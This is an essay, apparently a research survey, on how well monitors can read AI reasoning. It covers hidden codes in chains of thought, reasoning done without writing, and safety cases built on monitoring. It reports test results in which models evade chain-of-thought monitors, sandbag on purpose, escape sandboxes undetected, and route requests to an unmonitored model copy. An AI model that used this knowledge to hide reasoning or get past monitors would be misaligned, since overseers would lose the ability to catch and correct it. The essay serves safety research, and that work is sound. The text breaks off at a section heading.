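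They also trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher while planting a flaw in a program, then measured how well different models could use the reasoning alone to find the input that triggered the flaw. The gap between the models grew as the number of GPT-4.1's training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. The models reading the reasoning had to answer a different question from the one the writer was working on, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

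The decoder beat an outsider by 27 to 52 points on the six loan codes, so the measure detected every code, including the two that survived rewording. The measure could also show whether a paraphraser had worked. After heavy rewording, the gap fell from 52 points to 13 for heading style but stayed at about 30 for interpretation of the facts.

Anwar and colleagues deliberately inserted all these codes, so they knew what information was hidden in each text and had correct answers to score the readers against. An investigator examining a deployed model would start with neither advantage.

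### Choosing the outsider

The measure depends on finding an outsider that is as able as the decoder but doesn't know the code. If the outsider is too weak, it will miss things stated openly in the text, and the gap will look like concealment. If it shares the decoder's code, the gap disappears. In the cipher experiment, the gap was smaller with outsiders based on GPT-4.1 than with those based on the newer GPT-5. One proposed explanation is that models from the same family share habits that help them decode each other's text. So the most capable model available isn't necessarily the best at reading a particular code.

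Counting the words an outsider doesn't know can't replace testing the outsider. In two tests, the outsider lacked exactly two of the decoder's words, but the normalised gap differed. It was 0.29 with the four-word coin-flip model as decoder and the two-word model as outsider, and 0.70 with the two-word model as decoder and the plain model as outsider.

An outsider can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the code. The researchers trained an outsider on 1,500 ordinary loan summaries, and it made the right decision on 68% of new ones. On summaries with the heading code, it was right only 48% of the time, because they were longer and more cautious than its training examples, and it approved almost everything. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%. The gap shrank from 52 points to 35, so about a third of it had come from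 unfamiliar style. They noticed the problem because they had built the task and expected a score near 70%, and without such a figure an overstated gap would be hard to spot.

Whether similar signals count as hidden can depend on the outsider. In a separate experiment with loan applications, RL taught a model to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. The outsider was the same model before this training, and it predicted the loan decisions as well as the trained model did, with 88% accuracy. The gap was therefore not positive, and Anwar and colleagues call this a public code because any capable model can read it. In the six-code experiment, the outsider had learned to judge ordinary summaries, and summaries that interpreted the facts favourably or unfavourably produced a gap of 28 points.

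The paper recommends using several outsiders of different ability, since a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a code. This is sensible for finding out whether a model is hiding something. A developer who cares more about what its own monitor misses could use that monitor as the outsider. A large gap would then be a problem even if the model had hidden nothing and the monitor wasn't good enough to follow the model.

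The choice of task can be equally misleading. ROT-13 changes letters but not digits, so when Anwar and colleagues enciphered reasoning about mathematics without spelling out the numbers, the outsider could still use it to predict the answer, and the gap stayed near zero. When they asked instead whether the reasoning mentioned being in a test, the gap rose sharply as they enciphered more words. An overseer who had asked only about the mathematics would have found nothing. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a range of tasks based on specific threats, but this helps only with threats that someone has thought of. The measure also misses information that a model saves for use after the test.

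A deceptive model could try to hide the gap by acting as if its own notes didn't help it. To be convincing, it would have to perform about as well as the outsider, so Anwar and colleagues suggest keeping the outsider's identity secret or using several outsiders at once. Researchers can also mismeasure the gap by accident if they fail to get the best performance from a model. They will see codes that don't exist if they underestimate the outsider, and miss real ones if they underestimate the decoder.

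Giving the outsider more time can narrow the gap. Outsiders worked out the meaning of the code words in the coin-flip code more often when the researchers made them reason for longer. The researchers also trained a small paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the decoder's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the text much more useful to the outsider, and the decoder could still use the text as before. The paraphraser had in effect learned to translate the code, which is more useful to an overseer than scrambling it. But the code had only four words, and the training required a suitable outsider and a task with known answers.

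## How much reasoning can stay out of the text?

A model can do some reasoning entirely in its activations, without writing it down. Overseers can reword a text or compare what different readers get from it, but neither method recovers this reasoning. A monitor that reads text therefore depends on limits to how much reasoning a model can do this way.

Until recently, models could do little reasoning without writing it out. In late 2025, a leading model that wrote out no working could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take a person three or four minutes. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, estimated that GPT-6 Astra could do the same with problems that take a person about half an hour, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra also controls what it writes much better than earlier OpenAI models did. Models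 still have to write out their reasoning when it is long enough, but fewer tasks now need reasoning that long.

### Layers, positions and written tokens

A model with 60 layers can perform only a fixed number of sequential operations before it outputs each token, however hard the question is. If each layer could do exactly one step of an argument, the model could complete at most 60 steps per token.

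Writing lifts this limit because each new token passes through all the layers again. In theory, as Korbak and colleagues note, a chain of thought (CoT) makes a transformer strictly more powerful. Let d again be the longest chain a model can complete without writing and h the length of the chain a task requires. The model then has to write down intermediate results at least

⌈h/d⌉ − 1

times, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a chain of 30 steps, that is nine times if d is 3, twice if d is 10, once if d is 15, and never if d is 30. A monitor thus loses most of its chances to see intermediate results well before the model can do without text altogether.

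The value of d depends on the problem as well as the number of layers. In the game with a ball under one of five cups, a model that follows 16 moves one at a time needs 16 steps. If it instead combines the moves in pairs, then combines the eight results in pairs, and so on, it can compute the overall effect in four steps. With eight steps, it could handle 256 moves. On problems like this, doubling the depth can much more than double the length of the hidden reasoning, if the model has learned the shortcut and can do enough work in parallel. Other problems have no known shortcut of this kind.

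Extra token positions let a model do more work in parallel, even when the tokens mean nothing. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with small transformers that had to decide whether any three items in a list of numbers added up to zero. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 triples, and a model can check each one without knowing the result for the others. The transformers did much better on long lists when a row of dots came before the answer. They learned to use the dots only from training examples designed for the purpose, and commercial models of the time didn't seem to benefit from filler tokens.

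Newer models do benefit from extra tokens. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, refers to an earlier experiment in which recent models solved more mathematics problems when the prompt included filler tokens or repeated the problem. Later results from Baherwani and colleagues also suggest that filler helps. But filler adds positions, not layers, so it doesn't let a model complete a longer chain of dependent steps. It would help more with comparing many options at once than with making a plan in which each move depends on the last.

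### Text as computation and text as rationalisation

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish two roles for written reasoning in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. A model might turn down a loan because of the applicant's nationality, then rationalise the decision by writing about the applicant's debts. But if a model has to work out a route through a company's network, its notes may be part of the computation, and it can't find the route without them.

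Earlier experiments had shown models misbehaving without mentioning it in their CoT, which made CoT monitoring look unreliable. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran similar experiments but made the misbehaviour hard enough to require several steps of reasoning. The models then revealed in their text what they were doing. They could learn to obscure their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

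So an unfaithful explanation of an easy decision is weak evidence about whether a monitor would catch a plan that is hard to work out. A result like this can also become outdated, because whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model. A task that a 2025 model could do only by writing out its reasoning may fit into a single forward pass of a stronger model.

### Recurrent depth

Developers can increase the number of serial steps without adding layers by using the same layers more than once. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. Its activations pass through the same 22 layers twice before it produces a token, which makes 44 layer applications with only 22 layers of stored weights. Reusing the layers saves memory for weights, but the second pass takes about as much computation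 as 22 additional layers and needs its own cache entries. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added too little to be worthwhile.

Other models repeat layers more often. The 2025 research model in the table repeats only the middle four of its eight layers, and whoever runs the model chooses how many times.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Passes | Layers applied per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
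| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| 3.5-billion-parameter research model | 8 | 8 to 64 | 36 to 260 |

Some designs use more passes for some tokens than for others. After each pass, the Universal Transformer of 2018 computes a probability of stopping, and it stops once the sum of these probabilities crosses a threshold. The research model in the table can stop when two successive passes give nearly the same prediction for the next token.

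The extra passes seem to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. The research model stopped improving on a common-sense benchmark after about eight passes, but kept improving on mathematics and programming. Raschka also describes a 2025 study in which repeating layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed the amount of memorised information. This is bad for monitoring, which relies on models being unable to do much multi-step work unseen.

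A looped transformer's passes leave no text, but the model can still write a chain of thought, with more computation behind each token. Kahn therefore goes too far in writing that the final answer is the model's only natural-language output. With L layers and r passes, the longest hidden chain is still limited to about r × L layer applications, however many tokens the model writes, so a model with 50 layers and two passes is limited to about 100.

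Repeating layers within a position raises the limit on how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but doesn't remove it. The limit can disappear if the model also feeds its final vector back in at the next position. In a model with L layers, a hidden chain can then run through n × L layers over n tokens, or 50,000 for 50 layers and 1,000 tokens. Coconut works this way, and Raschka describes a design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, that mixes the final vector with the token the model has just chosen. In a one-billion-parameter base model, the design shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems without reducing accuracy, but this effect disappeared after instruction tuning.

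Astra reportedly uses the milder technique. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had restricted it to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses the technique but notes that this is not officially confirmed. Pachocki said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which Raschka points out would also fit a model with more ordinary layers. OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't use this ratio to calculate Astra's.

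Pachocki's figure is still informative because it rules out a model that computes for hundreds of passes between words. If a task offers no shortcuts, doubling the depth only cuts the number of times a model has to write something down by about half. The figure doesn't show that the effect is small on problems a model can solve in parallel, or that later models will stay within the same factor.

Developers have a reason to go further. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison that kept compute per token, total parameters and cache size roughly equal. In that comparison, looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute. Even a 6.8% reduction would save a lot of money for a company training a frontier model.

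### How far models get without writing

The usual measure of no-CoT capability is a time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for problems that the model solves in 50% of attempts without writing out any reasoning. The horizon refers to human time, so a model with a 30-minute horizon still answers almost immediately.

Greenblatt estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in mathematics, and that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that include coding, knowledge and tool use as well as mathematics. It found that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes and that the horizon had doubled roughly every year. The research programme MATS summarised the median forecast,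 which has considerable uncertainty, as frontier models possibly exceeding 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics, and OpenAI reports the test in the system card. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI published a further estimate on 2 December. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested before it had exceeded about 6 minutes.

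| Model | Tasks | Horizon | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Mathematics | 3.5 minutes | Greenblatt |
| GPT-5.5 | 43 benchmarks | About 3 minutes | Redwood Research |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Competition mathematics | 3.6 minutes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Competition mathematics | 30.9 minutes | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, December | Competition mathematics | About 40 minutes | 凤凰网 |

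At a doubling every nine months, going from 3.5 to 30.9 minutes would take about 28 months, but Astra came out a little over eight months after Greenblatt's post. This comparison is rough because the tests use different problems. Astra and Sol took the same test, however, so Astra's ninefold lead over Sol is hard to dismiss as a difference in method.

AISI warned in September, though, that Astra may have seen some of the problems or their solutions during training, and that this contamination may have inflated the estimate. A model that remembers an answer doesn't need to reason, in text or otherwise. The best check would be to test Astra on problems written after its training ended.

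A horizon in human minutes is also a poor measure of serial steps. People spend much of their time doing arithmetic, recalling theorems or trying cases one by one, and a model can do a lot of this in parallel. So a half-hour horizon in competition mathematics doesn't imply a half-hour horizon in planning a cyberattack. If a covert plan needed five stretches of unwritten reasoning and each succeeded half the time, the whole plan would work in only about 3% of attempts. But Redwood Research treats the horizon as a lower bound on how much a model could reason without revealing it, since a better prompt might bring out more.

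### Control over the written part

A model that does less of its work in text has more freedom over what the text contains. Until recently, models couldn't do much with that freedom. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tested 13 models on benchmark problems with instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

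Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning (RL), by more than a factor of ten for one small open model trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at that point, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

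The rate was much higher in September, when OpenAI ran the same test suite on Astra. Short CoTs are easier to control, so OpenAI compared only CoTs of similar length, which means Astra's habit of writing less can't explain the increase. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction.

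AISI's separate test also ranked Astra above Sol, but with higher scores of 93% and 48%. In both tests, control weakened as the reasoning grew longer. AISI's December results suggest that recent models still have difficulty leaving specified content out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. These tests measure how models respond to explicit instructions, not how often they shape their reasoning without being asked.

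In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to identify a historical official from a nickname while thinking about anything except the question. GPT-5.5 and Sol still named a candidate in their reasoning, but Astra described a quiet room and then answered correctly. Astra could answer from its activations, and it had enough control to fill the text with something else. The description did not help it reach the answer, so this is not steganographic reasoning.

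Astra's ordinary reasoning is also harder to read than Sol's, although AISI found it generally understandable. It is more compressed and contains more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI expects that context would explain some of those phrases but not all. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in the later turns of a long task.

### What monitors lost with Astra

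In OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests, where the model isn't asked to hide anything, a monitor reading only Astra's CoT catches less than one reading Sol's, mainly because Astra writes less. OpenAI found in December 2025 that longer CoTs are easier to monitor. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's CoTs are much shorter than Sol's and more often nearly or completely empty, and Astra scored lower on almost every test.

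Most of the gap closes when the researchers compare CoTs of the same, longer length, but it remains on a few tests, including one about destructive actions and one about whether a patient's opinion influences medical advice. OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to Astra having less need and less inclination to write out its reasoning. Comparing CoTs of the same length can't fully separate these two causes.

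A monitor could learn more from the actions than before. In some tests, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less well. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

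In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, a decoy system built to be attacked. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the instructions didn't mention monitoring. When Astra learned that a monitor would read only its reasoning, but wasn't told to evade the monitor, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught considerably fewer attacks. Some of the successful attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

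The task in that result still involved some text, because tool calls are tokens and their results come back to the model as text. Each call therefore lets the model use all its layers again. An agent can also keep track of a plan in the files it creates and the commands it runs. This helps a monitor that reads actions, and the full-context monitor in the honeypot test caught every attack. Reading actions helps less when they look innocent. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately and avoid detection, CoT-only monitors caught it far less often than they caught Sol, and OpenAI's own first-layer monitor rarely caught it even with the actions in view.

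AISI's December tests suggest that the trend extends beyond OpenAI. Its researchers had models try to escape a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can access, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it didn't disclose, reached 32%.

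The 45% excludes episodes in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test episodes. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of all episodes there ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, which fits the argument that difficult misbehaviour is harder to hide.

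AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated". AISI had warned in May that this was likely to happen.

Outsiders often have even less to read. During AISI's pre-release tests of Astra, the user-facing interface supplied summaries of the reasoning, but up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had planned to use such summaries for monitoring.

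### Capability, architecture or accident?

OpenAI's explanation is that more capable models need to write less. Pachocki and colleagues found in November that models with lower perplexity reason better without a CoT, and draganover sees a strong correlation between the two in data from several sources. Raschka adds that a shorter CoT can be a sign of fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, but few people would call Sol unmonitorable just because it uses fewer.

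This probably accounts for a large part of the decline, but Astra's jump is harder to explain this way. The horizon had grown steadily for years, then rose almost ninefold from one OpenAI model to the next. If perplexity were the whole explanation, Astra should lie on the same line as OpenAI's earlier models in a plot of no-CoT horizon against perplexity. A point well above the line would suggest that something else contributed, or that contamination inflated the horizon. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has begun to do.

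Recurrent depth could plausibly explain the rest. The November study found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning, and draganover argues that looping adds to the effect of lower perplexity. But the factor of two limits how much extra depth could have contributed, and both Pachocki and Raschka doubt that architecture is the main cause. OpenAI could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they use loops, then comparing their horizons.

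Extra depth might help a model follow an odd writing rule while solving a problem, but training seems more likely to explain Astra's control over its text. In March, OpenAI saw RL reduce control, whereas in the November study both RL and model-generated training data could increase it. These findings are compatible because the small model in March was trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewarded it for following instructions about style, while frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks.

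Accidental pressure on the CoT could have the same effect. OpenAI's policy is not to reward or penalise the reasoning of frontier models directly, and its investigation of the earlier accidental grading resolved most of Redwood Research's concerns. But pressure can also be indirect. If a developer discards bad-looking examples of earlier models' reasoning and trains a new model on the rest, the selection favours presentable reasoning much as a reward would. The public evidence doesn't show whether Astra's training involved any such pressure.

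What developers can repair depends on the cause. If a model can still write out its reasoning but has stopped doing so, training might restore the behavior. Bakker and Anwar tested an extra training stage on three models whose CoTs had become less informative through earlier training, which in one case compressed them and in another taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded first. But it can't make a model need to write out a step that it can do without writing. A model trained to write out such a step will be easier to monitor in ordinary use, but could still skip it if hiding it were useful.

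## What the gap does to safety arguments based on monitoring

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that an AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. The easiest kind to make is an inability case, in which developers argue that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm. Developers have mostly relied on these, but Julian Schulz expects models to become too capable for them soon. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, he considers two replacements. Developers could argue that safeguards would stop the model if it tried to cause harm (a control case), or that the model reliably wouldn't choose to cause harm even though it could (a trustworthiness case).

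Reading a model's chain of thought (CoT) could support either a control case or a trustworthiness case. In a control case, a monitor reads the CoT while the model is in use, and someone intervenes if the model plans something harmful. In a trustworthiness case, testers look for harmful intentions before release. OpenAI already relies on such arguments, and Pachocki and colleagues describe monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases. Anything missing from the text therefore weakens the case for using a model at all.

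### An argument in two parts

A safety case can't assume that a chain of thought shows everything a model computed. Schulz instead combines the claim that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without written reasoning with the claim that a monitor would recognise that reasoning.

One example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's servers. The developer runs its usual self-exfiltration tests while preventing the model from writing any reasoning. If the model fails, it would need its chain of thought to escape. The developer then has to show that the model can't put its reasoning about escape into a code, and that the monitor flags such reasoning when the model writes it plainly.

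This argument can hold even if much of the CoT is unfaithful. The model can pad its CoT with irrelevant reasoning or do harmless arithmetic silently, as long as it can't work out how to cause a catastrophe without readable reasoning. But the argument covers only one danger at a time. Schulz says the developer must make a separate safety case for any other route to catastrophe that needs no readable reasoning.

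Both claims depend on premises that are easy to miss. The table matches each premise with the kind of failure that threatens it.

| Premise | Failure that threatens it | How well it holds for current models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests without written reasoning find the model's real limit | Omission | Uncertain, because a model can underperform on purpose |
| The dangerous task lies beyond that limit | Omission | Less often than before, as no-CoT capability grows |
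| The reasoning the model has to write would look suspicious | Omission of the incriminating part | Depends heavily on the task |
| Words mean the same to the model and the monitor | Encoding, and occasionally multi-token units | Mostly, though some phrases in frontier models' reasoning remain unexplained |
| The text is about what it seems to be about | Disguise | Mostly, with more doubt where the visible task leaves many arbitrary choices |
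| The monitor receives everything the model's text passes forward | Segmentation | Yes, if software re-tokenizes the text and none of it is missing |

Tests of what a model can do without written reasoning can overestimate or underestimate it. If evaluators block the CoT but let the model reason in its answer, they will overestimate what it can do silently. This makes the safety case harder to build but doesn't make it unsafe. Underestimating the model is worse, because the developer will believe that the model needs its CoT when it doesn't. Evaluators could underestimate the model if they leave out filler tokens that would have helped, or if the model deliberately does badly.

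It is also unclear how hard evaluators should try to make a model hide its reasoning. For a control case, Schulz thinks they should give the model every kind of help a prompt can provide, since a widely deployed model will come across published papers on the subject. In a trustworthiness case, the monitor has to work only during testing, when the developer controls what the model reads. Enough reinforcement learning (RL) against a monitor can defeat it, so both cases also need an estimate of how much similar pressure the model was under in training. Nobody has a rigorous way to compare that pressure with the amount of RL that defeats the monitor.

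A correct alarm is useless if nobody acts on it in time. OpenAI's monitoring system ranks the problems it detects and pages the security team only for those with the highest priority. In tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes kept its sabotage below that priority.

### How quickly protection shrinks

Suppose 80% of dangerous tasks need written reasoning, and a CoT monitor catches 95% of those and none of the rest. It catches 76% of all dangerous tasks (0.80 × 0.95). If models improve until only 50% of the tasks need written reasoning, the same monitor catches 47.5%. Even a monitor that caught every task that needs written reasoning would catch only 50%, so improving the monitor can't make up the loss.

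Let n be the share of tasks that need written reasoning, c the share of those that the CoT monitor catches, and a the share of the remaining tasks that some other safeguard catches. Then

share caught = nc + (1 − n)a

The last column of the table assumes that a monitor of the model's actions catches 60% of the tasks that need no written reasoning.

| Tasks that need written reasoning | CoT monitor alone | With action monitor |
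| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 76% | 88% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 67% |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has a list of dangerous tasks to count. They are also calculated as if all tasks were equally harmful. If the worst tasks need the longest reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues expect, a CoT monitor protects against more of the total harm than these shares suggest.

The averages are also too optimistic because they assume that the model attempts tasks at random. A model that wanted to avoid detection would pick a task it could do without writing out its reasoning, and the chance of catching it would then be a, however high n might be. A developer therefore has to ask whether the model can do any catastrophic task without a CoT, which is a much stricter test than whether most tasks still need one.

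### Does evasion stop where written reasoning begins?

OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion is mostly limited to tasks that take little reasoning. Astra could evade CoT-only monitors in several tests, but when it had to solve hard mathematics secretly during a coding task, the monitor always detected it. On this view, improvements in no-CoT capability reduce n but leave c high, so the two-part argument still works for hard tasks.

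Some of OpenAI's other results fit this. In one test, models had to escape a sandbox and disable a monitoring process while working on ordinary coding tasks. Astra was best at avoiding the CoT-only monitor when it used little reasoning. With more reasoning, it seemed more likely to slip and mention the escape. In the sabotage tests, which used reconstructed versions of OpenAI's internal services, Astra was better at avoiding CoT-only monitors when it had step-by-step instructions, which left it less to work out for itself.

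The inference is weakest where it assumes that necessary reasoning is also incriminating. Suppose a museum caretaker planning a theft writes down the guards' shifts, which cabinets have new locks and when the loading bay is empty. He couldn't carry out the plan without these notes, but he might write the same ones for his job. His employer could read the whole notebook and suspect nothing, even though none of it is in code. He only has to leave out his intention to steal, which he can remember without writing it down.

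This may be even easier for a model than for the caretaker. A harmful goal that comes from training or an earlier message can influence every forward pass without being written down. The model still has to write out the long reasoning that the task requires, but that reasoning might be only about file sizes and schedules. A model's failure to disguise mathematics as software engineering doesn't show that it would have to write anything suspicious here, because the written reasoning would contain nothing to disguise.

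This adds another factor to the calculation. Let s be the share of the tasks needing written reasoning in which that reasoning reveals the plan. If n is 80% and s is 75%, a CoT monitor that catches 95% of those cases catches 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.95, or 57%, of all dangerous tasks. If n is 50%, it catches about 36%.

The sabotage tests contain hints of this. When Astra had step-by-step instructions, it wrote longer CoTs as its reasoning budget increased, even in the successful runs that the CoT-only monitor missed, so it did not evade the monitor by writing less. In another run, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing real benchmark work. It described the change as a permitted test, and a specialised monitor that could read everything didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. Both examples come from tasks with detailed instructions, so they don't show that Astra could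 work out a difficult plan this way.

The best reply to the objection is that a difficult plan requires decisions as well as harmless facts. The caretaker must decide what to do if a guard arrives early and which exit would leave the least evidence, and these decisions make sense only in light of the theft. If a model needs to write out such decisions, a monitor can recognise them, and any that the model doesn't write out must be simple enough for it to make without writing. There is therefore still a limit to what a model can hide, but it depends on the difficulty of the incriminating part, which may be much easier than the whole task. The limit also rises as models do more without writing.

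A harmful plan must usually end in actions, too. In the sabotage tests, monitors that could see Astra's actions did significantly better than those reading only its CoT. A monitor built for that setting, with access to the full transcript, caught almost all of the successful sabotage, and a full-context monitor caught every sandbox escape. By contrast, for the earlier models that Guan and colleagues studied, CoT-only monitors did much better than action-only ones. However, the tests differ, and disabling a monitoring process looks suspicious whatever the model writes about it.

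OpenAI designed the sabotage monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms. A deployed monitor would have to limit them, because flagging even 2% of a million harmless runs would give reviewers 20,000 false alarms to check. Action monitoring may also come too late, whereas the CoT can reveal a plan before the model acts.

### When there is no action to see

Monitoring actions helps least with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A sandbagging model gives a wrong answer or writes worse code, as an honest but less capable model would. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

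OpenAI instructed models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A CoT monitor for sandbagging caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes, even when Sol was told to avoid detection. When Astra was told the same, the monitor caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor could read the whole transcript but caught almost none from either model. On software-engineering tasks, that layer caught 2.1% of Astra's sandbagging, and the CoT-only monitor caught none. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

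Getting a question wrong on purpose may take little reasoning, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's inference. But they undermine the safety case the inference is meant to support. Developers use capability tests to show that a model can't do something dangerous without writing out its reasoning. If a model fails those tests deliberately, n will look higher than it is, and the developer will trust the CoT monitor with tasks the model can do silently.

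A model could also try to distort tests of monitorability. OpenAI told models to be more or less monitorable while they worked on coding problems with no honest solution. Astra could make its cheating harder, but not easier, for a CoT monitor to catch. This is mildly reassuring, because a deceptive model would try to make its CoT look more informative in tests than in deployment. Astra was following explicit instructions, so the results show more about what it can do than what it tends to do.

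### Why clean text proves less than suspicious text

Suppose one run in a hundred involves sabotage, and a monitor flags 45% of those runs and 1% of the rest. If the monitor flags a run, the probability of sabotage rises from 1% to about 31%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 0.56%.

With recall r and false-positive rate f, a flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by r/f, which is 45 here. A clean result divides them by (1 − f)/(1 − r), which is only 1.8. If the monitor had 95% recall, a clean result would reduce the probability of sabotage to about 0.05%. So a clean result is strong evidence only if recall is high, whereas a flag can be strong evidence even if the monitor misses half the cases, provided that false alarms are rare.

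Developers can't measure a monitor's recall on misbehaviour that nobody has found, so they measure it on planted cases and hope that it carries over. But recall can depend on whether the model knows about the monitor. In the honeypot test, recall fell considerably when Astra learned that something was reading its CoT, even though it hadn't been told to hide anything. Clean text from a model that has a reason to hide something is therefore weaker evidence than ordinary tests would suggest.

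Reading more transcripts may not help much. A thousand clean transcripts would be strong evidence against sabotage if the monitor missed it at random, but if the model never writes about its sabotage, the monitor would miss it in all thousand.

Training can also make a CoT look clean without anyone intending it. Some developers try to protect the CoT by penalising only bad outputs, using monitors that can't see the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this isn't enough, for two reasons. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and produce safe-looking CoTs. And because a safe-looking CoT makes a safe output more likely, rewarding the output can reinforce the CoT that came before it. The paper also introduces two countermeasures that improve the trade-off between monitorability and performance.

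It is hard to think of ordinary training that would teach a model to confess to sabotage it hadn't planned. Suspicious text can still be misleading, for example when a model considers a harmful option and rejects it. But a reviewer can check flagged text against what the model did next, whereas a clean transcript doesn't indicate which actions to check.

### Reading activations as well

A monitor that reads activations could detect a step even if the model never writes it down, so it addresses omission more directly than any improved text monitor. There is some evidence that activations contain information a text monitor misses. Bakker and Anwar cut off CoTs from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at different points and sampled its continuations. Two language models read the question and the partial CoT and predicted whether the continuation would be safe. A probe made the same prediction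 from the activation at the last token.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe continuations. Guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano, text | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, text | Probe, activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 63.8% | 71.4% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 64.5% | 68.5% |

The probe beat the stronger text monitor by 4 to 8 percentage points on all three benchmarks. But neither text monitor was a frontier model, so a more capable model might have closed the gap. All the monitors fell well short of the 95% assumed in the illustration.

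The main doubt about probes is whether they can detect behavior they weren't trained to detect. Developers have plenty of harmful requests to train probes on, but few real examples of a model concealing a plan. Investigators also can't tell from a probe's score why the probe gave it, whereas they can follow a sentence of reasoning and quote it to others. Methods that decode activations into words may help, but they can get important details wrong, as can methods that decode coded reasoning.

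The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that interpretability methods could eventually replace CoT monitoring but don't yet provide the same level of insight. *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, lists activations among five sources of evidence for overseers, along with behaviour, the CoT, memory systems and training for honesty. Drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, it concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers intervene. It recommends investing in newer techniques as fallbacks, which is reasonable, but a fallback that still needs years of research may not be ready when text monitoring fails.

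### Training models to write more informative reasoning

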